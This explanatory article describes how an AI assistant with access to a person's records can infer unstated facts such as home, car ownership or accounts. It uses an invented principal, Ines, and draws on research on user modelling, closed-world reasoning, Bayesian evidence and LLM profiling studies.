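# How an AI assistant can infer unstated facts about the person it works for

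## What an assistant knows about a person who never told it

An AI assistant that reads someone's mail, calendar and payments often has to act on facts that nobody has told it. To arrange a home repair, it needs the person's address, and to pay a parking fee, it needs to know which car. It can look up some of these facts, but it has to work out others from what it can read, and sometimes from what is missing. For example, someone whose bank statements show no payments for fuel, car insurance or garage bills probably does not own a car.

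The person an assistant acts for is the *principal*. An *assistant agent*, or agent for short, is an AI system that can read a principal's records and act for them, such as by paying, booking or writing. *Records* are everything about the principal that the agent may read: chats, mail, calendar, payments, files and locations. The agent uses these records to build a *profile*, a collection of stated, observed and inferred facts about the principal.

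Many people gained access to assistants of this kind in 2026. In November, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Google's assistant Gemini would carry out tasks free of charge in six countries. Gemini draws on emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026), and it can phone businesses and complete purchases. Other connections are read-only. OpenAI's ChatGPT can read balances and transactions at more than 12,000 financial institutions but cannot move money, Quartz (2026) reported in May. In November, Google (2026) let Gemini users in the United States connect its payment app, Google Wallet, which is also read-only according to *Google Wallet now lets Gemini analyze your spending* (Sood, 2026). If an assistant wrongly infers that someone owns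 a car, it will give odd advice about fuel costs if its access is read-only, but may pay a bill for the nonexistent car if it can make payments.

### Stated, observed and inferred

Suppose the profile of Ines, an invented person used as the example from here on, contains the fact that she lives in Porto. If Ines once wrote "I live in Porto" in a chat, that is a stated fact. If the agent found an electricity bill with her name and a Porto address on it, the observed fact is only that a supplier sent her a bill at that address. Concluding from the bill that Ines lives in Porto is an inference, because she might let the flat to students or pay the bill for her mother. An *inferred fact* is a conclusion about the principal that no record states.

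In a Google demonstration reported by Newsroom America, Gemini looked through past statements after a surprise electricity bill of $389 and identified the home's heat pump as the cause, because the pump was switching on at around 4 p.m., during peak pricing. Gemini could read the amount directly, but it had to infer the cause.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), a study that also showed ChatGPT users conclusions drawn from their own chats, describes the process as two hops. The first hop extracts facts that the user put into a message, which current products call memory. The second hop derives something further from those facts. In the paper's example, Alice asks a chatbot to help write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She has not mentioned her role at work, how she gets on with the manager or what is wrong with her, yet a language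 model can plausibly infer all of it from general knowledge about workplaces. The research system in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates "observations" from "propositions", and attaches a confidence score to the propositions.

An assistant's inferences about a person can go wrong in different ways from its records of what the person said. A stored statement is wrong if the person misspoke, the software misread it, or the person's circumstances have since changed. An inferred fact can be false even when every record behind it is accurate and up to date, as with the landlord's electricity bill. The principal is also less able to catch a false inference. Ines, who may well remember telling her agent where she lives, won't know about a conclusion it never showed her.

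### Why people leave these facts out

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979), an early paper on how software can represent its users, gives reasons why asking people about themselves at the start is not enough. It takes too many questions, and people are unreliable sources about themselves. Rich cites work by the psychologists McGuire and Padawer-Singer, who found that people describing themselves tend to mention whatever distinguishes them from the rest of their group. For example, a resident of Porto among other residents has little reason to mention the city.

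In ordinary communication, people also leave out what they expect listeners to infer. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an online AI textbook at artint.info, gives the example of a holiday resort. If the resort were next to a beach, whoever described it would mention the beach, so leaving it out suggests that the resort is somewhere else. Defaults like this work only if the listener shares them, and an agent that is new to a person does not yet know what that person finds obvious.

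People also leave out facts because they do not realize the facts are relevant. Kass and Finin (1987), in *Rules for the Implicit Acquisition of Knowledge About the User*, studied transcripts of about 100 conversations from a Philadelphia radio show on personal finance. One caller had $2,250 to put into an 18-month certificate and asked whether to take a variable or a fixed rate. The host learned only through a series of questions that the caller also had $5,000 in a money market fund and owned three stocks. Kass and Finin derived a rule from such calls that when people omit a relevant fact, they do not know of it, do not know that it is relevant, or do not know its value (the due date of a certificate, for instance). They add that people dislike showing ignorance and so keep quiet about what they are unsure of. Under any of these explanations, silence about a fact does not mean that the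 fact is false. If the host had taken the caller's silence about stocks to mean that he owned none, the advice would have been based on a mistaken view of his finances.

People usually don't mention what they do not own because there is too much of it. Someone with a single brokerage account has no reason to write to every other broker about not having one there. When such a fact does come up, it tends to come up indirectly. *Human-AI Grounding*, a set of lecture slides by Shaikh, shows a profile entry recording that the user owns no suitable formal wear. The evidence shown beside it is a message in which the user jokes that he was ten when he last wore a suit. The entry has the top confidence score of 1.0, which seems too high because many people own a suit they never wear.

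An agent needs these facts because everyday requests depend on them. In another of Google's examples, Woodward asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book an early Friday service appointment for the family's 2019 Honda Odyssey. The request only makes sense if the family still has the car and somebody can bring it in on Friday morning. Gemini also needs a location to find the nearest dealerships, and the request doesn't include one. Shaikh calls the general problem a grounding gap: two people build up shared knowledge as they talk, but with a language model, the user has to supply it.

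Linguists call the things that a sentence takes for granted its presuppositions. Kass and Finin proposed that a system may assume that users believe the presuppositions of what they say. This rule is useful, but it only lets the system infer what users believe, and people can be mistaken about their own affairs. They forget that they closed an account, or mix up the names of two banks.

### What a missing record means

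What the agent infers therefore depends heavily on how it interprets a gap in the records. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) compares the two standard interpretations in logic and database research.

The *closed-world* reading treats anything not recorded as false. Reiter's example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, the flight does not connect them. This reading makes it unnecessary to record negative facts, which far outnumber positive ones in large domains. Even in a toy table of four teachers and three students, Reiter recorded four facts about who teaches whom and would have needed eight more to list who does not. However, the closed-world reading "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented".

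Under the *open-world* reading, anything not recorded is unknown. Querying Reiter's table for teachers who do not teach student B returns nothing, although any person looking at it would name the two teachers who have no entry for B. The table records only four facts, and none of them rules out a fifth that nobody wrote down. The open-world reading therefore never produces a false "no" from a missing entry, but it can reach a true "no" only if someone has recorded the negative fact.

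Reiter thought that the closed reading suited most applications. It suits a flight schedule because an airline sets out to list all its flights, but nobody tries to make an inbox complete. If Ines's agent applied the closed reading to everything, it would conclude that she has no dentist because she books by phone, and no second bank account because the agent can read only the first. If it applied the open reading to everything, it could read all her correspondence, find no mention of a car, and still draw no conclusion about whether she has one. Researchers who work on large collections of facts combine the two readings for this reason. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes partial-closed world assumptions, which treat some parts of a collection as complete and leave the rest open. An agent needs something similar, and it has to decide for itself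 which parts of a person's records to treat as complete.

### From Grundy to assistants with memory

*User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces work on these problems to the late 1970s, when Allen, Cohen and Perrault studied how a computer could recognise a speaker's beliefs and goals from dialogue, and Elaine Rich built a program called Grundy.

Grundy was a program that acted as a librarian and recommended novels. It asked new users for a few words about themselves, and each word could trigger stereotypes, which were bundles of traits that tend to occur together. A first name such as John triggered the stereotype for men, which predicted a taste for thrills and fast plots. A general stereotype for any person filled the remaining gaps with weak default values. Grundy then merged what users had said, what their reactions implied and what the stereotypes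 predicted, and stored a confidence rating and a justification with every entry. In a sample session, a user described himself as Jewish, among a dozen other things. Grundy inferred from this that he was interested in the relationship of man to God, and offered him a novel about a young woman who nearly becomes a nun. When he turned it down, the program went through its stored justifications one at a time until it found the false belief, and replaced it.

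Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. They liked the sound of 102 of 141 suggestions (72%) when Grundy used the user model, and 54 of 114 (47%) when it picked books at random. Part of that gap may come from how Grundy described the books, because it chose which features to mention to suit the reader in the first condition and at random in the second. Rich acknowledged that stereotypes have limits. Grundy predicted that ten users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine were. The tenth was not, despite matching three stereotypes that all predicted the interest.

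Over the next two decades researchers turned this part of the software into reusable components. *Generic User Modeling Systems*, Kobsa's 2001 history, describes um, a toolkit by Judy Kay that kept a list of evidence for and against each item about a user. Each piece of evidence had a source, a time stamp and a type, so a developer could tell what the user had entered from what the system had observed or derived by a rule. Kobsa found that the systems online shops later used mostly went straight from behaviour to response, with no explicit statement about the person. A shop can recommend a roof box because similar customers bought one, without recording that this customer owns a car. That is enough to sell roof boxes, but an agent deciding whether to pay a road toll needs to know about the car.

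Neural networks dominated the field from the later 2010s, and Purificato and colleagues describe them as learning representations of users' preferences directly from raw data. Chat assistants with lasting memory store explicit facts again. ChatGPT's Saved Memory feature, for example, condenses past conversations into stored items, and on several platforms users can read and delete what the assistant has kept, as Monteiro and colleagues note. These lists mostly hold first-hop facts, and users usually can't see what the assistant could conclude from them.

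### Ines and her three messages

Ines's agent can read three years of her email and calendar and one bank account. These figures, and all later numbers about her, are illustrative. Ines lives in Porto, owns no car, and has never had an account with Halden, an invented broker, but none of this is written in her records. The agent has to infer these facts to add them to her profile.

Ines writes, "renew my resident parking permit". The request implies that she lives in a zone that issues such permits, that she already has one, and that there is a car to park. Her home in Porto fits the request well enough, but a car doesn't fit what the assistant knows about her. She might use one that belongs to an employer or a partner.

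Ines also writes, "sell the shares in my Halden account". This makes sense only if the account exists and holds shares. The agent has found no sign of either, but it can see only one bank account and only three years back.

The last message is a text from an unfamiliar number demanding payment of an unpaid road toll. It assumes that Ines, or someone in her car, used a toll road. Ines did not write the message, and its sender gets paid if the agent accepts that assumption. An agent that treated her records as closed would reject all three messages as mistaken, including the one about a permit she may need, while one that treated them as open would find nothing in her profile to count against the toll demand.

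## Inferring facts from traces in the records

A *trace* is an item in the records that a fact tends to leave behind, such as an insurance bill when someone owns a car. A single trace seldom establishes the fact, because something else may have produced it. For example, a person who buys fuel may be renting a car. An agent therefore has to weigh several traces together and consider what else could explain each one.

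### The General User Models pipeline

Shaikh and colleagues designed their General User Model to infer facts about a person without a fixed list of facts to look for. The model is a growing collection of plain sentences about one person, and the system rewrites them as new observations come in.

The first step is to observe. Small programs collect raw material, such as emails, notifications or screenshots that a vision model turns into text, and label each item with its source and time. A filter then removes items the person would probably not want included, such as a banking password.

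Next, a language model writes out how the observation bears on the user, then proposes a statement. From screenshots of someone switching between a draft paper and a recipe video, it produced "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." The same model then rates from 1 to 10 how well the evidence supports the statement, and the system rescales the rating to a maximum of 1. A wedding invitation on the screen justifies 1.0 for "is invited to a friend's wedding", but only 0.4 for "needs to buy or rent a suit", which isn't written anywhere.

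The system then uses a keyword search to retrieve older statements that might be relevant to the new one, and the language model labels each as identical, similar or unrelated. In the last step, revision, the language model receives the old and new statements with the observations behind them, and writes a revised statement with a new confidence score, which may be higher or lower. For example, Ines's agent might infer "Ines lives in Porto" from an electricity bill with a confidence of 0.7, retrieve an earlier statement that she receives parcels there, and raise the confidence to 0.9.

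The retrieval step quickly reduces the weight of old statements. The published formula multiplies a statement's relevance by exp(−2 × decay score × age in days), so even with a decay score of 0.1, a ten-day-old statement keeps only 14% of its relevance. This suits an assistant that follows what someone is doing this afternoon. An agent that has to recall a home address from last month's bill would need a much slower decay, or none, and the system lets applications turn the decay off.

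### How accurate the statements were

Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on the email of 18 people. Each person exported their last 200 messages and rated ten statements from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. They judged 76% of the full system's statements true. A version that processed one email at a time, with no retrieval or revision, did about as well, at 74%.

Retrieval made more difference to the confidence scores. The researchers measured these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that revised statements without retrieving related ones. Every statement given top confidence was true, and most of the remaining error came from true statements given too little confidence.

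Shaikh and colleagues call these scores well calibrated, but the Brier figures are only weak evidence of that. A system that gave every statement the same confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, almost as good as the 0.17 they measured. In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days and found 79% of the statements true. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 the system would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. An agent should therefore check its confidence scores against facts it already knows before relying on them.

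The accuracy figure also covers whatever the system chose to state, including easy facts, such as that a participant was aware of the risks of investing. Finding the right street address is harder. One participant reported that the system had taken a phishing email as evidence of their interests, with fairly high confidence. This kind of error matters for an agent with access to an inbox. The text that demands a road toll from Ines could mislead her agent in the same way if the agent took it as a sign that she drives.

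### Combining traces: where Ines lives

The language model in this pipeline sets its confidence by overall judgement, but probability theory offers a more explicit method. Suppose Ines's agent has narrowed her home down to two Portuguese cities, Porto and Braga, and starts with even odds. For each trace, it estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the trace would be if she lived in Porto than if she lived in Braga. If the traces are independent, the agent can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the starting odds by each trace's ratio.

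An electricity bill for a Porto address favours Porto by 20 to 1, and parcels delivered to Porto favour it by 10 to 1 (both figures are illustrative):

odds for Porto = 1 × 20 × 10 = 200 to 1

That is a probability of 200/201, or 99.5%.

Suppose that everyone who lives in Porto has both traces, and that among people in Ines's position who live in Braga, 5% have a Porto electricity bill and 10% have parcels sent to Porto. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the 10% figure is the same for people in Braga with and without the bill, so 0.5% of them would have both traces.

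But people in Braga who pay for electricity in Porto usually have a reason, which may also explain the parcels. Ines might live in Braga and let out a flat in Porto. The bill would be in her name because the rent includes electricity, and the parcels would contain a kettle and curtains for the tenants. Suppose everyone in Braga with a Porto bill is such a landlord, and 80% of them also have parcels sent to the flat. Then 4% of people in Braga have both traces (80% of 5%). The odds that Ines lives in Porto are 25 to 1, a probability of 96%, and the chance of error is about eight times what the multiplication gave. If all the landlords had parcels sent there, the parcels would add no evidence beyond the bill, and the odds would stay at 20 to 1.

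If the agent then finds a monthly payment into Ines's account with the reference "rent", the case for Porto gets much weaker. A landlord would have the bill and the parcels wherever she lived, so neither is much evidence of where her own home is. The agent needs traces that depend on where Ines spends her time, such as supermarket payments on weekday evenings or appointments with a local dentist. Even these can mislead, since someone who commutes from Braga may shop near the office.

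Repeated traces need the same caution. Ines's three years of mail could hold 36 monthly electricity bills. If the agent multiplied the odds by 20 for each bill, it would reach a 47-digit number, even though all the bills come from one contract and a landlord would receive all of them too. The agent should count the bills as a single trace, because the later ones mainly show that the contract is still running.

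Language models can make a similar mistake when they combine evidence by judgement. In an example from Shaikh and colleagues, the system merged two statements about a user's interest in ice cream recipes, each with a confidence of 6 out of 10, into a broader statement with a confidence of 10. If each 6 is treated as odds of 1.5 to 1, the starting odds are even, and the two statements are fully independent, the combined odds would be 2.25 to 1, or a confidence of about 7 out of 10.

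The calculation also compares only the candidates the agent included. If Ines lives in Guimarães, a town near Braga, the agent will still report high odds for Porto, so it should keep some probability for "somewhere else".

### Other explanations for a trace

Letting out a flat is a confounder, meaning something other than the inferred fact that could have produced the trace. The table lists the usual confounders, with invented examples from Ines's records.

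| Confounder | Trace, and the mistaken conclusion | What the agent could check |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | She orders a child's bicycle helmet, so she has a child | The delivery name, or a birthday party in her calendar that week |
| Shared account | Someone orders car mats on a shopping account that she shares with her brother, so she owns a car | Which saved card and address the order used |
| Partner's purchase | A joint bank account shows fuel payments, so she drives | Which of the two bank cards paid |
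| Old address | A shop sends parcel notices for a street in Braga, so she lives there | The date of the last delivery that she collected |
| Work purchase | She buys train tickets to Lisbon every month, so she has family there | A repayment from her employer for the same amount |
| Someone else's record | Her inbox holds a car insurance policy that she helped her mother renew, so she owns the car | The policyholder's name |

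*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors occur with real data. The researchers paid 465 people in the United States to install an app that collected their calendar entries, contacts, current location and ten photos. Llama models drew conclusions from each kind of data, and a further step picked five per person that seemed sensitive, specific and likely to be right. Participants rated 48.8% of these as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate.

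These figures may overstate the system's accuracy, because nearly a quarter of the conclusions concerned "you or someone close to you". That wording makes a conclusion more likely to be true but less useful. An agent about to renew a parking permit needs to know whether the car belongs to Ines or to her brother. However, Radway and colleagues regard their accuracy as a lower limit, since they used modest open models and allowed only three minutes of computing per person.

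Many of the participants' explanations of the errors match the confounders in the table. Of the errors, 18.7% involved the wrong time, such as still connecting a user with an organisation they had left. Another 11.9% attached a fact to the wrong person. In one case, the system inferred from photos of someone beside a horse that the user might own or ride one, but the person in the photos was the user's daughter. In 4.3% of the errors, the system mistook a renter for a homeowner, and in 3.4% it mistook the phone's current location for the user's home, in one case while the user was in a doctor's office.

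A third of the errors, the largest group, concerned money. The system tended to infer people's income from the neighbourhood they were in. This may be less of a problem in the wider population, because 28.7% of the participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of Americans overall. Still, an average for an area is weak evidence about one resident. Conclusions that drew on calendar entries were more accurate than most, at 59.3%. A calendar entry often includes a person's name and a date, which helps prevent two of the most common errors. The system inferred a pregnancy from an entry that consisted of a name and the word "Ultrasound", and the participant confirmed that a sister-in-law was pregnant.

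### What shared accounts do to purchase data

Purchase records can be used to measure one confounder. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) trained simple models on 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 US customers who had also answered a survey about themselves. For each customer, the models received only a list of product categories marked as bought or not bought.

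The researchers reported AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models reached 0.912 for being female, 0.868 for being 55 or older, 0.728 for regular smoking and 0.612 for diabetes.

The diabetes result is low partly because the survey asked whether the customer, anyone in the household or anyone sharing the account had diabetes. When Berke and colleagues kept only people who lived alone and did not share their account, the figure rose to 0.819. This restriction removed other people's purchases from the data and also made the answer refer to the buyer alone. The gender question was always about the customer personally, so only the first change applied to it. The gender result still rose from 0.912 to 0.968 for women, which suggests that other people's purchases had made gender harder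 to infer. People who live alone may also differ in what they buy, so the increase may not be due only to removing other people's purchases.

Before inferring a trait from a purchase, an agent should therefore find out who uses the account and consider how common the trait is. In a second analysis, Berke and colleagues found that buying a container for used needles multiplied the odds of diabetes by more than seven. About one household in eight in the survey reported diabetes, which is odds of roughly 1 to 7. If the multiplier is seven, an otherwise average household that buys such a container has only about even odds of diabetes. Some purchases make a trait less likely. Buying tampons, for example, lowered the odds that the customer was 55 or older.

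More data helped with some traits more than others. With a random 15% of the product categories, the models already exceeded an AUC of 0.8 for gender, while the AUC for diabetes was still rising when they had all the categories. AUC measures how well a model ranks people across a population, but an agent that works for one person needs to know what share of individual conclusions would be right, which AUC does not give.

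### From Reddit profiles to forced guesses

Research on language models as profilers began in earnest with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave nine models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, age and income. GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. It could use clues as small as a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", from which it placed the commenter in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. After the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names, GPT-4 still got about 55% of the locations right.

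The 85.5% measures agreement with Staab and colleagues' own labels, because they did not know the true answers. They labelled the profiles by reading them, with the help of search engines and the names of the forums. They kept only the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain", about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for eight attributes and 520 people. The result shows that GPT-4 could match careful human readers where the text held enough evidence. It does not show what GPT-4 would have claimed about the other three quarters, where a sensible answer would often be "unknown".

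Researchers have since extended such inference to personal photos, whole albums and the advertisements a platform shows someone, according to *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025). In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested it against better labels. They used comments from 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex beside their usernames, and removed comments that stated either directly. They also used 269 synthetic users with eight attributes.

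GraphProfiler turns each post into a small set of linked notes, such as "part-time work" or "budgets for essentials", and links each note to its post. To infer an attribute, the language model searches these notes and cites the ones it used. GraphProfiler correctly inferred 84.6% of the real users' attributes and 86.7% of the synthetic users' attributes. Khan and colleagues reran Staab's direct method on a newer model, GPT-4o, and it did somewhat better (92.1% and 88.7%), although it failed on seven real users with very long histories.

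GraphProfiler's advantage is that someone can check its evidence. For the real users, it typically cited about 3% of a person's posts. Khan and colleagues took 30 users whose attributes it had inferred correctly and deleted the cited posts. Its success rate fell from 100% to 73.3%, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of random posts. The cited posts mattered, though in most cases the rest of the history was enough for a correct guess. Some of those guesses may have been lucky, since one of the two attributes was sex, which is easy to guess correctly by chance.

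Khan and colleagues obtained their main results by telling the model never to answer "Unknown" and to make a low-confidence guess if it had no direct evidence. In a separate test, they showed a model only the cited posts and let it answer "Unknown". The success rate fell to 51.9% for the real users and 58.2% for the synthetic ones. The amount of text had also changed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from allowing "Unknown". When the researchers showed the model random posts instead, it got only 7.5% and 4.9% right. A forced guess at someone's sex would be right about half the time, so the model must have answered "Unknown" to most of these questions.

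The scoring was also more lenient than an agent's tasks would allow. Khan and colleagues accepted a correct country when the true answer was a city, so "Portugal" would count as a success for Ines, but it would not help her agent find the right parking office. Their instructions for location still include a rule worth copying, which is to separate the current home from childhood homes, past addresses and travel, and to give most weight to present routines such as commuting and paying rent.

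A better test would report separately what a system infers from evidence and what it fills in by guessing. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026), which studies what the logs of an agent's calls to other software reveal about its user, does this in two stages. The system first selects the attributes it will commit to, and the researchers count how many it selects and how many of those are right. It then guesses the rest. The researchers also run the same model with no information about the user, to see how well it would do from general knowledge alone.

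Models sometimes guess facts about a user without being told to. *DAIQ* (2025) tested 18 models on questions that gave no hint of who was asking, and found that they often assigned the asker demographic traits anyway, usually those of the dominant social group. Telling the models to abstain when unsure reduced this markedly. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) found a similar problem in assistants with memory, with 12 models going beyond the evidence in 35% to 49% of their personalised claims.

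Ines's agent should therefore be free to leave an entry blank. Her Porto electricity bill and her supermarket payments may together be enough for the agent to record where she lives. But they are almost no help in telling whether she owns the flat, because owners and tenants both pay for electricity. If the agent had to fill in "owner" or "tenant", it might wrongly choose "owner" and later remind her about property tax on a flat that belongs to her landlord.

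## Inferring that the principal does not have something

Ines's records contain no fuel payments, no car insurance and no mail from Halden. Whether her agent may conclude that she has no car and no Halden account depends on its *coverage*, meaning how much it has read of the records where signs of them would appear. Its coverage of a bank account is complete if it has read every transaction, but its coverage is small and hard to measure if it has looked at only the first page of search results.

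*Over-closure* means concluding "no" from missing traces when coverage does not justify it. An agent that had read one month of bank statements would over-close if it told Ines that she had never paid Halden. *Under-closure* means answering "unknown" when full coverage justifies "no". An agent that under-closes might ask Ines to look through a statement it has already read in full.

### The coverage rule

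Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a formal rule for when a gap justifies "no". They write S(q) for the scope of the question and S(E) for the scope that the evidence covers. If the evidence contains no sign of the thing in question, the answer is "no" only when

the evidence is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything the question asks about lies within what the evidence covers. If either condition fails, the answer is "unknown".

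In one example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The list of titles stays the same and never contains the phrase, but its description changes. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown", because a matching paper might have ranked lower. If it is the official index of the main track, the answer is also "unknown", because the list is complete for that track but the question was about all tracks.

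Suppose Ines asks whether she paid Halden anything from her current account in 2025. The table shows what her agent could answer from different evidence, none of which mentions Halden.

| What the agent has read | Is it complete? | Does it cover the question? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full 2025 statement of her current account | Yes | Yes | No |
| The top 20 results of a search of her transactions for "investment" | No | No | Unknown |
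| The full 2025 statement of her savings account, attached to an email | Yes | No, it is the wrong account | Unknown |

An agent that searches a large mailbox instead of reading it will often be in the situation described in the middle row. A search that ranks messages by similarity of meaning can return 20 results even if none is relevant, so Halden's absence from them is weak evidence. An exact search for the word "Halden" gives better evidence. If it finds nothing and the index includes every message, no message contains the word. But the broker might write under its parent company's name, or send statements as scanned attachments that the index leaves out.

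A source can be complete and still not answer the question. Min and colleagues built test questions in which the evidence covered the wrong period, the wrong level of a hierarchy, the wrong population or the wrong attribute. Ines's bank records could have any of these problems. They might cover only January to June instead of the whole year, one account instead of everything she holds at the bank, or her own payments instead of her household's. They might also list only card payments and leave out direct debits, which she might use to pay for car insurance.

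The agent also has to work out whether a source is complete, and few sources are labelled as complete. Min and colleagues also varied how clearly completeness was indicated, from evidence labelled as the complete list to evidence whose completeness follows only from the type of source. In the trickiest version, the text mentions a complete source but shows something else. For example, Ines's bank might send a monthly email that announces her full statement but shows her three latest transactions. Language models often treat partial evidence as complete when nothing marks it as partial.

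Some of the test questions came from real drug labels. To establish that a label's warnings do not mention a condition, a reader needs the full Warnings and Precautions section. One numbered subsection is not enough, and neither is the Highlights summary at the top, which is explicitly not exhaustive.

The agent can only use the rule to establish what the records contain. Ines's full current-account statement shows that no payment to Halden left that account in 2025. She could still have opened a Halden account in 2019 and paid nothing into it since. The agent also has to judge how reliably such an account leaves traces before concluding that she doesn't have one.

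### Keeping track of what the agent has read

To apply the coverage rule, an agent needs a list of the places it has read completely. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner with such a list, whose contents it calls local closed-world information. The planner was built for a "softbot", a program that carried out file tasks on UNIX computers. The softbot treated anything unrecorded as false (the closed-world reading) only where it had seen everything, and as unknown (the open-world reading) everywhere else.

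Their main example is the UNIX command "ls -a", which lists all the files in a directory. Suppose the softbot runs it on a directory called /tex and sees paper.tex and proofs.tex. It has then learned that the directory contains these files and no others. It cannot store a separate fact for each absent file, because infinitely many files are not in the directory. Instead, it adds a single statement to a second database that its main database contains every file in /tex.

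The softbot first looks for the fact in its main database and returns the stored answer if there is one. Otherwise, it checks whether a statement in the second database covers the question. It answers "false" if one does and "unknown" if none does. Ines's agent could do the same by storing a statement such as "the transactions on her current account from December 2023 to November 2026 are complete". The exact command also matters, because plain "ls" leaves out hidden files, much as a mail search may leave out the spam folder.

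Complete knowledge can also become incomplete. If the softbot knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, it no longer knows all the lengths. The same happens when a new file arrives, although the softbot only has to measure that file to restore complete knowledge. Moving a file out leaves the softbot's knowledge complete, because it still knows the lengths of the remaining files. Likewise, each new payment from Ines's account makes her agent's coverage incomplete until the agent reads that payment.

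Golden and colleagues mainly wanted to stop the softbot from looking for things it already knew. On a set of 22 file problems, 13 of them solvable, the softbot executed 55 steps and used 109 seconds of computing time with local closed-world information. Without it, the softbot executed 724 steps, used 966 seconds, and ran out of time on eight problems. The information clearly helped when a goal was impossible, because the softbot could give up once it had looked everywhere relevant. An agent that doesn't keep such information may search Ines's mail for Halden again whenever the subject comes up.

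The planner assumed that its information was correct and that nothing changed without its knowledge. The softbot relaxed this assumption slightly by giving its beliefs expiry dates. Mailboxes often change without the agent's knowledge. For example, Ines may delete a message before her agent reads it, and the agent's list would then cover less than it indicates.

*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition in GAVA, an agent that does household tasks in a text-only simulation. People correct the agent as it works, and their corrections may be wrong. GAVA accepts that an object is not in a place only after it has inspected the place and received a complete list of its contents that does not include the object.

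In one run, GAVA had to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated user told it that the saltshaker was in cabinet 2. Accepting and rejecting this claim unchecked each had an expected loss of 0.5, while the penalty was 0.25 for asking the user and 0.10 for looking, so GAVA went to look. The cabinet was closed, which was no evidence either way. GAVA opened it, got a list of its contents, a glass bottle and a plate, and rejected the claim. It drew no conclusion about other cabinets. It also does not treat seeing an object in one place as proof that the object is not in another, because the simulation sometimes lists the same object under two overlapping places. Similarly, if Ines had an account with another broker, that would not show that she has none with Halden.

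With complete inspections, GAVA and a simpler agent that always checked both judged all 972 test corrections correctly. This was almost certain to happen because the simulation always lists everything visible in an open container. Cheng and colleagues also tried a version that could skip an inspection by relying on where such objects usually are. This version needed fewer actions and questions, but made four factual errors in 340 scenarios and four more in another 308.

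### "I would have known"

People draw the same kind of conclusion from gaps in their own knowledge. Robert Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, asks why he believes that he has no older brother. His parents never told him so, and he did not piece it together from other evidence. He believes that "if I did have an older brother I would know about it", and he knows of none. In Moore's notation, P is the claim that he has an older brother and LP means that he believes P. The argument is then short:

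P → LP (if he had an older brother, he would believe it)
not LP (he does not believe it)
therefore not P

Moore contrasts the older-brother argument with a guess based on a general tendency. If most MIT graduates are eldest sons, then Moore, an MIT graduate, is probably an eldest son. If an older brother turned up, the guess would be wrong, but most MIT graduates could still be eldest sons. The conclusion of the older-brother argument, however, has to be true if its premises are. If a brother turned up, Moore would have to give up the premise that he would have known about him.

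Ines's agent might infer that she has no car because many people in the centre of Porto do without one, or because it has seen no insurance payments and assumes it would have. If it later learns that she has a car, the point about Porto still holds. But the assumption about the payments was wrong, so the agent should recheck whatever else it concluded on that basis, such as that Ines has no motorbike.

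Moore's logic takes as given that he would know if he had a brother. That premise may be false, since a father may never mention a son from an earlier relationship. Moore also describes an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and memory, whereas *Reasoning Situated in Time I* treats his brother problem for a reasoner that needs time to think. The difference matters for a new assistant. If it has indexed only a month of mail on its first morning, the fact that it knows of no car is hardly evidence that the principal doesn't have one.

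Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, looked at how people use this reasoning. They asked one man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he had not, and explained that it was "not something that one would forget".

In their first experiment, 14 students rated how likely various events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece remembered seeing an oriole and a starling, but no robin. The average rating was 1.26 when the students heard nothing about the person's memory, and −0.78 when they heard that the person could not remember the event. It was −1.46 if that person was an expert and −0.10 if the person was a novice. Ratings also fell further for memorable events, from 2.39 to −0.97, than for less memorable ones, from 0.12 to −0.59.

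Because the scenarios were invented, these ratings show what the students found convincing but not whether they were right. The effect of expertise applies fairly well to an agent, since an expert is someone with good coverage of a subject, but the effect of memorability applies poorly. Ines would remember denting a borrowed car, but her records might not show it if she paid for the repair in cash. They would show a €3 subscription every month, even if she had forgotten it years ago.

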